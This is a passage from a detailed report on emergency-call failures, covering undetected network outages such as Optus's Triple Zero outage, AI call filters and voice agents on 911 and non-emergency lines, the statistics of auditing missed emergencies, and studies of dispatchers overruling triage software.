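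From 10:13 a.m., at least five customers told an Optus call centre in Manila that they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre did not pass this on. At 1:15 p.m. the South Australian ambulance service rang Optus. Optus replied that it knew of no outage, but it began making test calls and declared a major incident 36 minutes later.

Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, first said that no alarms had alerted the company to the failed calls. He later told the committee that the outage was a "totally personnel failure". The timeline supports parts of both statements. Staff had enough information to investigate, but no alert showed that people were failing to reach Triple Zero. Both this outage and the one in 2014 went unnoticed because people misread the signals they had. In 2014 there were thousands of alarms, but nobody understood what they meant.

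After restoring service, Optus still did not know which customers' emergency calls had failed. It told the government that about ten calls might have been affected. Nokia searched the exchange's data and found no failed calls, because they had never reached the part of the network that normally records them. Engineers devised another method and found 100 affected customers that evening, then possibly 524 more. Optus later put the total at 455. Its first welfare checks, in which staff ring back people whose emergency calls failed, began at 8:34 p.m., about 20 hours after the first failed call.

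### Two, three or four deaths

Optus learned of three deaths during its welfare checks, and police in Western Australia reported a fourth two days after the outage. Mediaweek (2025) gave the number as four on September 22. One of the dead was a newborn in South Australia whose grandmother could not call for help on her mobile phone. In October, Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* gave the communications department's figure as three, without explaining the change. Information Age reported that by December Optus was saying police had linked only two deaths to the outage.

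The latest figure, two, is probably the best, although it comes through Optus, which benefits from a lower number. The Department of Infrastructure cannot easily check it. Because of privacy rules, the department usually receives data without names and does not learn what happened to individual callers, according to its *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026).

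The sources also seldom define "linked". A person who died after a failed call might have died anyway because an ambulance would have come too late. None of these sources cites an inquest finding that a connected call would have saved someone.

### Penalties in Australia

This was Optus's second major failure in two years. The first was a nationwide outage in November 2023. The communications regulator found that it left 2,145 people without access to the emergency service and that Optus failed to make 369 welfare checks (ACMA, *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024). Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties.

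The regulator took the 2025 case to the Federal Court on July 30, 2026, partly because another outage had come so soon. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of two obligations, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it, so the figure is not a count of lost calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total, roughly 20 times what Optus paid for the 2023 outage.

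Optus's board had already promised penalties for individuals, ranging from lost pay to dismissal, and accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. In June 2026, Optus said it had introduced stronger monitoring of Triple Zero (Optus, 2026). On September 11, another fault disrupted its voice calls in three states for 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026). Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) states in its headline and summary that the fault blocked 46 emergency calls and that Optus said it had responded immediately. This outage may have been shorter because monitoring had improved, but a fault in ordinary calls is also easier to notice.

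### Why the centre sees only a quiet night

Phone companies learn of most network faults from customer complaints. This works poorly for emergency calls. Few people call the emergency number on any given night, and those who fail to get through are busy with the emergency. They may drive to hospital or borrow another phone, and some may die. A caller who hears silence or a busy tone can't tell whether the problem is the handset, the reception or the whole network. In Australia, the few who did complain reached a sales and support line whose staff did not recognise the danger.

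The answering centre can't make up for this, because it has no record of a call that never arrived. In Australia, Telstra answers all Triple Zero calls and transfers them to the police, fire or ambulance service. It told the Senate inquiry that its systems had shown nothing unusual during the Optus outage, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Telstra answers about 32,000 calls a day, or roughly 1,330 an hour. The outage kept an average of 32 calls an hour from arriving. Chance alone would typically move the hourly count by about 36, even if nothing else changed from one hour to the next.

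### Monitoring for missing calls

An alarm on falling call volume works best for large, total failures. During the 2023 Optus outage, a comparison with the previous day's calls may have been what alerted Telstra, according to iTnews' *Comms dept staffers with Optus unable to call Triple Zero during outage*. Such an alarm works less well for a small centre at night. If a centre receives an average of λ calls an hour, arriving independently, the chance of no calls in t hours with the network working is e^(−λt). The table shows how long the silence must last before that chance falls to one in a thousand.

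| Average calls per hour | Silence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 27 min |
| 20 | 21 min |
| 200 | 2 min |

A rural centre could therefore lose every call for half the night before such an alarm became reliable. If it lost only some of its calls, as the Californian centres did, the alarm might never sound. Counting calls separately by carrier and district would help, although Telstra said it could see no drop even in its figures for calls from Optus.

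A better measure is the share of attempted emergency calls that succeed. After the 2014 outage, Intrado added an alarm that compares successful calls with all calls at each hub over 15 minutes. In the Optus outage, callers made about eleven emergency calls in an average 15-minute period, and eight failed. Such an alarm would almost certainly have gone off if it had counted emergency calls separately, since ordinary calls were mostly succeeding, and if it had used a record of attempts from a point before the closed gateway, since the usual records contained no failures.

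Companies can also compare records with one another. In 2014 TCS supplied routing instructions for 911 calls made over Comcast's internet phone service. After each instruction, TCS expected the answering centre to look up the caller's address in its database. On the night of the fault, it received far fewer lookups than the number of instructions it had issued, which set off an alarm. TCS warned Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies sent Comcast's 911 calls to a backup call centre. TCS, which had no access to Intrado's hub, had found a way around the fault more than three hours before Intrado fixed it.

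Test calls don't depend on real callers, and a company can place them automatically every few minutes, especially right after an upgrade. If test calls through the affected exchange during the Optus outage had behaved like real ones, each would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of succeeding, so a single test could have given false reassurance. The chance of five in a row succeeding would have been about one in a thousand.

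In October 2025, Chisholm said that a new code would soon require Australia's mobile operators to test phones and networks every six months. Tests that far apart can find lasting defects but can't detect a new fault as soon as it starts. They matter because a single model of phone can also fail without raising an alarm. Six days after the Optus outage, a caller in New South Wales could not reach Triple Zero because of outdated software on a Samsung phone, although no network was down. The investigation found a related fault in other older Samsung models, and an update could not fix about 49,000 of those phones.

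Even with monitoring, callers go without help until somebody responds to the alarm, so the best protection is to reroute failed calls automatically. Intrado's hubs now send each call they cannot complete to the other hub. The FCC concluded that this and the company's other changes would most likely have prevented the 2014 outage.

Australian mobile phones have a similar safeguard called camp-on, which connects an emergency call through another company's network. Only 66 callers got through that way during the Optus outage. Schott found that switching networks could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which the caller might hear only silence and hang up. Optus had also set its network to stop actively trying to connect an emergency call after 10 seconds, to help users of one Google phone, while other networks allowed 150 to 600 seconds. It has since changed the setting to 600, as iTnews' *Optus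 review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports. It isn't clear how many calls failed because of the shorter setting, since phones of the same model sometimes connected and sometimes did not.

Backups also need regular testing, even the simplest ones. After an earlier failure in its own Triple Zero service, Telstra found eight incorrect phone numbers for emergency services in its backup database, according to its *Our Triple Zero outage*.

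## Software that decides which calls a human hears

A call filter is software that can end, divert or resolve a call before any human hears it. If it wrongly turns away an emergency, the answering centre's staff see no sign of the error, as in a silent failure of the phone network, although the filter usually keeps a recording. New Orleans has used one on some of its 911 calls since 2023. Most other filters answer non-emergency lines, which also receive some emergency calls.

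### Queues, rankings, advice and filters

Several kinds of software handle calls before or while a call-taker does, and their errors have different consequences.

| Software | What it controls | What the caller loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | How long the call waits | Time |
| Ranking | Which waiting call staff answer next | Time, possibly a lot of it |
| Decision support | The advice a call-taker sees | The right response, unless the call-taker notices |
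| Call filter | Whether a human hears the call | Any human judgment of the call |

One of the plainest filters is in Arlington County, Virginia, where the answering centre's operations manager described it in Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. It runs on Amazon's cloud service and covers only the non-emergency line:

1. The software asks callers why they are calling and compares their words with lists of phrases for each topic, such as storm damage or a towed car.
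2. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the topic. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker.
3. A caller who says yes gets the offer of a text message with a link to the right web page.
4. If the caller accepts, the software sends the link, thanks the caller and disconnects.

Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a person. Between May 2024 and February 2025 the county recorded 74,601 interactions with these scripts, about 285 a day. Kane reports how many calls the system diverted but not how many of those callers needed urgent help.

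### The New Orleans rule

In early August 2026, national news outlets repeated a Shreveport Times headline saying that New Orleans would use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human. The newspaper later corrected the story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The agency that runs the city's 911 service set out the actual rule in Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026):

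1. Someone reports a car crash, and the centre notifies responders.
2. Another 911 call comes from within 200 metres of that crash while every operator is busy.
3. An AI voice says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether the call is about the accident at that location.
4. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human.
5. If the answer is "yes", the voice says that the centre knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and says that others may hang up.

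Fox News reports that the software is not a large language model and cannot end a call, send an ambulance or decide how urgent a call is. These limits make it a less strict filter than Arlington's, but it still filters calls because it tells callers they may hang up before a person has spoken to them. The district's director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that most people who answer "yes" thank it and hang up.

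The district's own account, which is the better source, is that the AI answers only when all operators are busy. On that account, a caller who reaches the AI would otherwise have been waiting in a queue, so the software seldom takes the place of a human who was free to answer. *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a Times-Picayune article republished by Government Technology, omits this condition and says that anyone calling from within the radius goes straight to the AI.

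The published figures are compatible with anything from a dozen to about a hundred callers a day leaving without speaking to a human. Fasold told Audacy that callers reach a human 90% of the time. The centre takes more than a thousand emergency calls a day, so the AI would answer roughly a hundred of them. *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study by Carbyne, which sells the software, gives a lower figure of just over 3,500 "events" in 90 days, or about 39 a day. It also says the system cut redundant calls by 30% "among triaged calls". If this means that three in ten callers who reached the AI then hung up, about a dozen calls a day ended without a human.

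### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

Voice agents cover a much wider range of subjects than the New Orleans filter, and they usually answer every call to the line, whether or not staff are free. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office put one on its non-emergency line on March 6, 2026, according to Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*. The agent asks what the caller needs, may ask follow-up questions and then routes the call. Figueroa's *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (2026) reports that callers join the queue for a 911 dispatcher if they ask for a person or the agent cannot classify their call.

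Fairfax County, Virginia, had tried something similar in a one-day test on August 19, 2025. The AI agent, ANET, spoke English and Spanish and took only calls that did not need police, fire or ambulance crews, such as questions about permits or complaints about last week's noise. The county said callers could always ask for a person if the call was urgent or the AI could not help. It hoped to extend the system that autumn to reports of minor property damage and of thefts that had happened days earlier.

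The centre serving Salt Lake County planned to start using its AI agent on December 4, 2026. It receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, and officials say 70% of them involve routine questions. Its director told KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* that the AI is "set very sensitive", so that any mention of an emergency sends the caller to a dispatcher. A sensitive setting misses fewer emergencies but produces more false alarms, a trade-off that also applies to triage scripts. To judge whether the setting is right, the centre needs to count both missed emergencies and false alarms.

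In Lake County, Indiana, an agent named AVA took more than 35,000 calls "within just months", according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Centres in several other states use agents with the same name, and at least some of these come from Aurelian, a Seattle company. In Clark County, Washington, the agent transfers callers who describe an emergency and passes on the details it has collected, so they need not repeat them, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*. In Oregon's Willamette Valley, a caller can reach a person by saying "dispatcher" three times. The fire official who runs that centre told Norcross (2026), in *Have a non-emergency?*, that the sound of a gunshot would also trigger a transfer. Each centre can configure its own rules, so the shared name does not establish that Lake County uses the same ones, though it may well.

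Britain's version takes calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, published on August 18, 2026, says that the line receives 20 million calls a year and that about four million of them should go to other bodies, such as councils, NHS 111 or the power-cut helpline. The software matches the caller's reason for calling to a list of likely reasons, then tells the caller how it has understood the call. The caller must accept or reject that interpretation. If the reason falls into a broad category, the software asks additional safeguarding questions. If there is any doubt, the call goes to the police, and callers can always ask for a handler. Otherwise, the software redirects non-police matters before the caller joins a queue.

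Fifteen forces piloted the system. Cumbria Police, which receives about 325 calls a day to 101, introduced it on the day of the announcement. The UK government does not currently support using AI to answer 999 calls, according to a government factsheet on police AI.

In the British design, callers hear the software's interpretation and can correct it, which is an advantage over a system that routes calls silently. This helps when the software mishears a word, but it helps less when callers have misjudged their own situation, because they will confirm an interpretation that matches what they said. The government says the safeguards ensure that the system never accidentally diverts anyone who needs the police, but it has published no error rate to support that claim.

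### Reconciling the San Diego figures

San Diego's numbers look contradictory, partly because they come under two company names. The newspaper reports credit the system to Hyper, while a promotional page credits Motorola Solutions. Both probably describe the same product, since Peel Police, a Canadian force with a similar agent, calls Hyper "a Motorola Solutions company".

The best estimate of the line's non-emergency volume is Figueroa's figure of nearly 400,000 calls a year. Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* gives both 350,000 and 250,000 on the same page. The Sheriff's Office also took more than 300,000 emergency calls, and a captain there put the total at 1,800 to 2,400 calls a day. With 400,000 non-emergency calls, the total would be at least 1,900 a day, which is within the captain's range, while 250,000 would bring it to only about 1,500.

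The 250,000 figure is 71% of 350,000, after rounding, and 71% is the "deflection rate" that Motorola Solutions advertises. The company may have labelled the number of deflected calls as the total, though it does not say so on its page.

After the agent's first week, the Sheriff's Office said it had kept almost 20% of non-emergency calls away from 911 dispatchers. The office expected that share to rise to nearly half once a team of ten people working from home was in place. The team also answers calls, so a diverted caller may still talk to a human. Motorola Solutions does not define deflection. If the 71% includes calls that went to the home-based team, the share that no human heard is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

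Other services' figures are no easier to compare.

| Service | Published share | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halton, Ontario | Just over 14% | Calls the AI handled entirely | Police |
| San Diego County, first week | Almost 20% | Non-emergency calls kept from 911 dispatchers | Sheriff's Office |
| Willamette Valley, Oregon | 60.7% | Calls the AI was "handling" in a trial | The answering centre |
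| San Diego County, later | 71% | "Deflection", undefined | Vendor |
| Volusia County, Florida | 98.5% | Non-emergency reports "resolved" | Vendor and sheriff |

The Halton figure, from Halton Police's *Serving with Excellence*, is the lowest and the most clearly defined, and it covers more than 41,000 calls. The Volusia figure comes from FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, which credits its information to Aurelian and the sheriff's office and does not say how anyone checked that a call was resolved. A call might count as resolved even if the caller gave up on the agent and drove to a police station, or hung up and called 911.

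### Calls that strain the rules

Suppose a man has a heart attack in a shop 100 metres from a crash in New Orleans while all the operators are busy. His wife calls 911, and the AI asks whether she is calling about the crash. She says no, or starts describing his chest pain, and returns to the queue. The rule works well here because it delays her by a few seconds, though the district does not say whether she keeps her original place in the queue.

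The rule is weaker when "yes" is true but incomplete. A driver may have seen the crash and also a pedestrian lying behind a parked van. The AI invites callers with further information to stay on the line, but the driver doesn't know what earlier callers reported and may assume that someone has mentioned the pedestrian. A call-taker could ask how many people are hurt. A caller who sees only a second crash at the same junction would also say yes when asked about an accident there. The 200-metre circle covers about 12.6 hectares, enough for several city blocks.

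The accounts of these systems describe one real misfire. When a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in January 2025, the first two people to call 911 reached the AI, which then passed them on to call-takers, according to the article that Government Technology republished. For about 20 seconds, the incident was classified as a hit-and-run crash. Both calls reached a person, so the safeguard worked. But the rule requires an earlier crash report nearby, and it isn't clear how the first calls about an attack could have met that condition. Either another crash was still open in the area or someone had already entered the attack as one. The second possibility would be more worrying, because it would mean that the first label given to an incident determines how the software treats later callers.

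Some callers cannot speak freely. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quoted a commenter who wondered what would happen to someone who had to be discreet and order a "pizza". In New Orleans, that caller would go to a human, because a pizza order is not a "yes". But the system could miss a caller who says "yes", they are calling about a crash, because an attacker is listening and a crash is a safe excuse. That caller can stay on the line, but the AI has no sign that the call is unusual.

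On a non-emergency line, the coded order could mislead the software. The British announcement lists complaints about delayed pizza deliveries among the calls that waste police time. A system built to turn such calls away must be able to tell a silly complaint from a frightened person's code. A human can ask a yes-or-no question or listen to what is happening in the room. The people most at risk would probably dial 999 or 911, which these voice agents do not answer, but someone pretending to make an ordinary call might choose the non-emergency number.

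A caller in New Orleans who stays silent should go back to the queue, because silence is not a "yes". Halton's agent transfers anyone it does not understand. The published rules for most other agents do not mention silence. A rule that callers must say "dispatcher" three times does not help someone who cannot speak. An open line with shouting in the background is harder for the software to handle than a gunshot, and the outcome depends on how it classifies sounds. The Willamette Valley official believes the agent can detect anxiety in a voice, but he cited no test of how often it does.

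If the software fails to understand a caller with a strong accent and sends them to a person, the caller loses time. If it mishears the caller without detecting the error, the caller may never reach anyone. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, warns that speech recognition could be unreliable with voices unlike those in its training data. New Orleans trained its system on recordings of local 911 calls, and the British government says it tested for accents and phrasing. Neither has published error rates for different groups of speakers, so there is no way to tell how large the gap in accuracy is or whether the training closed it.

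The number of languages a system supports does not show how well it understands callers. The Willamette Valley agent supports 45 and Salt Lake County's supports 30, while Halton's transfers anyone who needs translation, which avoids relying on a translation that nobody checks. Even a filter that defaults to a human can be unfair if it misunderstands some groups more often than others. If it failed to understand 5% of callers with one accent and 15% of those with another, the second group would end up in the queue three times as often, and a service that measured only missed emergencies would not detect the difference.

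Emergencies reported on a non-emergency line are the main test for voice agents. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, a television reporter called the non-emergency number about chest pain, and the agent began a transfer to a dispatcher while suggesting that the caller could also hang up and dial 911. CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes this single call, in which the reporter stated the problem in about the plainest words possible. Emergencies are harder to detect when callers do not realise they have one, as when someone complains about a beeping alarm without knowing that it detects carbon monoxide.

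Arlington's first script, for storm damage, shows how this could happen even when the software works as designed. It sent callers reporting fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights to a web page. Someone reporting a tree that had fallen on an occupied car would truthfully confirm that the call was about the storm, and the script would then offer a link. Most people would insist on talking to someone, or would have dialled 911 instead, but the script relied on them to do so.

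Fasold distinguishes firmly between his agency's emergency and non-emergency services. He told Axios that the agency will readily use AI for non-emergency calls because "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". He is right about nearly all such calls, but a few callers dial the non-emergency number in an emergency, and the agency cannot know in advance which ones.

### Why misses go uncounted

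An emergency service can count how many of the calls its filter sent to a person were harmless, because call-takers recognize them within seconds. But it can't calculate the filter's sensitivity, the share of emergencies that the filter caught, because no one hears the diverted calls and the service doesn't know how many of them were emergencies.

Ordinary record-keeping makes this worse. Motorola Solutions notes that before the San Diego agent arrived, calls that did not create an incident in the dispatch software did not appear in the office's data. New recordings and transcripts can fix that if someone examines them. In New Orleans, staff try to call back anyone who gives up while waiting in the queue, which counts as an "abandoned" call. If a caller tells the AI "yes" and hangs up, the call is not counted as abandoned, so nobody calls back. This saves staff work, as Fasold told Audacy,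 but it also removes a chance to discover a mistake.

A miss counts as a success in some performance figures. If an agent gives a web link to someone who needed an ambulance, and the caller hangs up, the diversion rate goes up. A missed emergency is discovered only if the person calls again and somebody connects the two calls, or if a complaint, inquest or liability lawsuit leads someone to review the recording.

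A service can look for misses by having people listen to a random sample of diverted calls, but finding none proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n audited calls contain no miss is

(1 − p)^n.

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance that an audit of 300 calls finds no misses is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore compatible with a 1% miss rate at the usual 95% confidence level. When a large audit of n calls finds no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3/n. The table applies this to 35,000 diverted calls, a volume similar to Lake County's in its first months.

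| Audited calls, none of them a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Possible misses in 35,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 350 |
| 3,500 | about 1 in 1,170 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 or 4 |

These are upper limits, and the real number could be zero. But a service would need about 30,000 clean audits to show that it missed fewer than one call in 10,000.

The New Orleans district says that its staff reviewed every call the system handled in the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives, according to Fox News. If that covered about as many calls as Carbyne counted in its 90 days, the miss rate was probably below 1 in 1,170. Even so, there could be up to 12 misses a year at 39 calls a day. The review is good evidence that the software seldom misheard "yes", but weaker evidence about callers who said "yes" but had seen something else, since the recording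 may contain only "yes" and a thank-you.

Random audits have a further problem on non-emergency lines, where emergencies are rare. If one call in 1,000 is an emergency, an audit of 300 random calls has a 74% chance of containing none, in which case it would find no missed emergencies even if the agent missed every one. The agent would miss a tenth of emergencies even at a seemingly excellent miss rate of one call in 10,000. In 35,000 calls, that would be three or four of 35 emergencies.

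Test calls are a cheaper way to measure this. If actors made 300 calls describing emergencies and the agent transferred every one, the service could be fairly confident that the agent catches at least 99% of emergencies like those. The scripts would have to include vague descriptions, background noise, silence and a range of accents, because a hundred plain reports of chest pain would repeat the Waukesha test. Actors tend to be easier to understand than people in trouble. The service could also check whether diverted callers dialled 911 within the next day, and ring back a random few to ask what happened.

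Cost is a poor reason not to do such an audit, at least in a large service. The recording of Norcross's call to the Oregon agent, about a stray dog, lasts 1 minute 49 seconds. Listening to 30,000 calls of that length would take one person around 900 hours, or five to six months of work. San Diego pays $150,000 a year to run its agent, and even at the first week's rate of nearly 20%, it would divert 30,000 calls in about five months.

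### What happens without a filter

Many centres can't offer callers a trained person who answers at once, which is the alternative critics tend to compare filters with. Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* cites a 2023 industry survey in which more than a third of American dispatch centres had vacancy rates above 30%. Fasold has put the New Orleans shortage at about 40% of full staffing, and Carbyne quotes him as saying a third of his call-taking posts were unfilled. Callers to the Willamette Valley's non-emergency lines had been waiting up to 25 minutes.

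A crash in New Orleans typically brings in 20 or more 911 calls. Carbyne estimates that the filter can deal with six of every 20 and save up to 16 minutes of staff time, or 2 minutes 40 seconds a call. If 20 crash calls reach a centre with eight call-takers at once, just before a call about a heart attack, and every call takes that long, the heart attack caller waits through two rounds of calls, or 5 minutes 20 seconds. If the filter removes six of the crash calls, which would probably have repeated what the centre already knew, the caller waits through one round, or 2 minutes 40 seconds. That difference matters a great deal if the patient's heart has stopped.

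The average benefit is smaller than in this worst case. Carbyne, the vendor, says that distressed callers got an answer "up to" 40 seconds sooner on average, which leaves the actual average unclear. Fasold estimates that the filter saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day. At 2 minutes 40 seconds a call, that is 45 calls, which roughly matches Carbyne's daily count, though both figures may rest on the same estimate of time saved per call.

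Callers who wait too long also hang up, and until someone calls back, nobody hears them, just as nobody hears a caller whom the software wrongly turned away. During a surge of crash reports, call-takers therefore have to return abandoned calls as well as answer new ones. A fair test would compare the emergencies that a filter misses with those that are answered too late, or not at all, without one. New Orleans could attempt this by comparing abandoned calls before and after autumn 2023. Neither the district nor Carbyne has published such a comparison, so the case for the filter is plausible but unproven.

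The case for the software is strongest where it answers only when nobody else can. It is weaker for voice agents that answer every call, since some of those callers would have reached a person quickly. San Diego's average hold for callers routed to dispatchers was 128 seconds on one Tuesday after the launch, against 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but two days could easily differ for other reasons. The county is also hiring ten people to take non-emergency calls from home, with lower pay and shorter training than 911 dispatchers receive. More people would ease the shortage without leaving any caller unheard by a person, although the county evidently thinks it needs both the staff and the software.

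New Orleans is testing, outside the live system, whether the same method could handle other clusters of calls, and says it won't expand until it can ensure the technology works properly. Crashes are a good place to start because they have a fixed location and many witnesses, and callers mostly repeat one another. In a shooting or a building fire, the tenth caller may be the first to see where the gunman went or which window someone is trapped behind, and a filter that invited that caller to hang up would lose that information.

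## When staff overrule the software, and who turns out to be right

Staff who hear a call can usually reject the software's recommendation, which is called an override. The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff reject. Dispatch software can count overrides automatically, but the count does not show whether staff were right.

### Four outcomes behind one rate

Staff can follow or overrule the software's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The table compares two invented services that use the same software, which gives the right priority in 900 of every 1,000 calls. Staff at each service overrule it 100 times. In this example, staff who overrule wrong advice always choose the right priority.

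| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 880 | 810 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong advice, overruled | 80 | 10 |
| Right advice, overruled | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Final errors | 40 | 180 |

The software alone would make 100 errors. Staff at Service A reduce that to 40, while staff at Service B raise it to 180.

Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that staff catch, and f the share of its good advice that they reject. Then

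override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

Staff improve on the software only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice, which means that more than half of their overrides must be right. This gets harder as the software gets better. If it is wrong in 1% of calls, staff who reject 1% of its good advice must catch 99% of its errors to break even.

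That rule treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't in triage. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless response, an urgent response is justified when the chance that the patient needs it is above about 2%. Most upward overrides could then prove unnecessary and still have been good decisions. Lowering a priority would require near certainty that the call isn't urgent.

A low override rate may mean that the software is good. It may also come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or from staff who disagree but comply. The dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* all considered their protocol mandatory, and one had learned that it "is a procedure to be followed." Many followed it strictly and sent ambulances they thought were unnecessary, partly to protect themselves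 against complaints.

A high override rate may mean that the software is bad or that staff wrongly distrust good software. In a small proportion of the English calls studied in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, callers described signs of cardiac arrest but staff did not send a cardiac arrest response. The researchers thought that following the protocol more strictly might help.

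Following wrong advice is automation bias only if the call-taker had some reason to doubt it, and often the software's questions don't cover anything that would provide one.

### London call-takers who raised the urgency

Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, tested whether call-takers can sense danger that scripted questions miss. They examined a year of London Ambulance Service records for calls that staff had placed at a higher level than MPDS recommended. They compared calls raised from Charlie to Delta with calls left at Charlie, and calls raised to Echo with calls at Delta.

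The study measured whether the patient was in cardiac arrest and whether the crew "blued in" the patient, meaning they treated the journey to hospital as an emergency. If the call-takers' instincts were good, both outcomes should have been more common among the raised calls. The odds ratio is the odds of an outcome among the raised calls divided by the odds among the others, so 1 means no difference.

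| Calls raised by staff | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie to Delta | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 |
| Charlie to Delta | Emergency transport | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 |
| To Echo | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 |
| To Echo | Emergency transport | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Clawson and colleagues concluded that the results contradicted the belief that call-takers can accurately tell when a patient needs more than MPDS recommends.

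The intervals are far too wide for that conclusion. An odds ratio of zero means that no patient in the raised group had a cardiac arrest, but an upper limit of 41 implies that the group was very small. At the usual rate for Charlie calls, the expected number of cardiac arrests in the group was only about 0.1, so finding none is almost uninformative. The result for emergency transport is more informative, but its interval suggests that only a handful of the patients whose calls staff had raised to Delta were transported as emergencies. The odds of emergency transport in the raised group could have been anywhere from a third of the odds for other Charlie patients to more than double.

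The study also covered only decisions to raise a call's priority. It did not examine calls that staff should have raised but didn't, or whether staff can safely lower a priority.

The five researchers had a stake in the answer. Clawson created MPDS, and four of them were among the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch staff who called themselves the "stewards" of MPDS in the 2025 letter by Scott and colleagues. That is a reason to be wary when the conclusion goes so far beyond the data, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

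A physician writing in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS; Unusual DNR Orders; `Vertical` Response Times* (2007) nevertheless called the study "good evidence" for structured protocols and urged services to use adherence as a measure of quality. This would probably reduce overrides, but it would discourage correct ones as well as mistaken ones.

### The Copenhagen trial

The best-known experiment on AI advice in dispatch took place in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The software is now seven or eight years old, so its accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but how staff reacted to its alerts is still relevant.

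The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics who also took the calls. The model listened to each call and recalculated every second the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

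Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, reported that the model suspected a cardiac arrest in 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were randomised. After the researchers excluded false alerts and other calls, such as those in which someone had already started CPR, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
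|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). The data fit anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of almost seven percentage points, so the trial did not show that alerts are useless.

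The trial also had little chance of showing a benefit. The researchers had planned for a ten-point improvement, based on the gap between the model and dispatchers in earlier recordings. But dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been only 9.5 points better. Their rate was this high because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, which presumably had the clearest signs.

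Across all the calls the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests and the model recognised 85.0%. But the model also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the system suppressed the alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. If they had acted on every alert immediately, they would have caught 22 more arrests in the alerted group and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

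### When ignoring an alert makes sense

Those 22 missed arrests have given the Copenhagen dispatchers a reputation for ignoring good advice. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why they ignored it. She suggests that they had too little training and distrusted a system that gave no reasons. She also mentions the false alerts, which alone may explain the dispatchers' behavior.

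Of the 2,581 alerts in the alerted group, 2,122 were false. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was talking would have been right to dismiss most of them. The more relevant measure is how often the alert was right when the dispatcher disagreed with it, which can be roughly estimated from the trial's figures. Across both groups, acting on every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, so the dispatcher was right in about 28 of every 29 disagreements.

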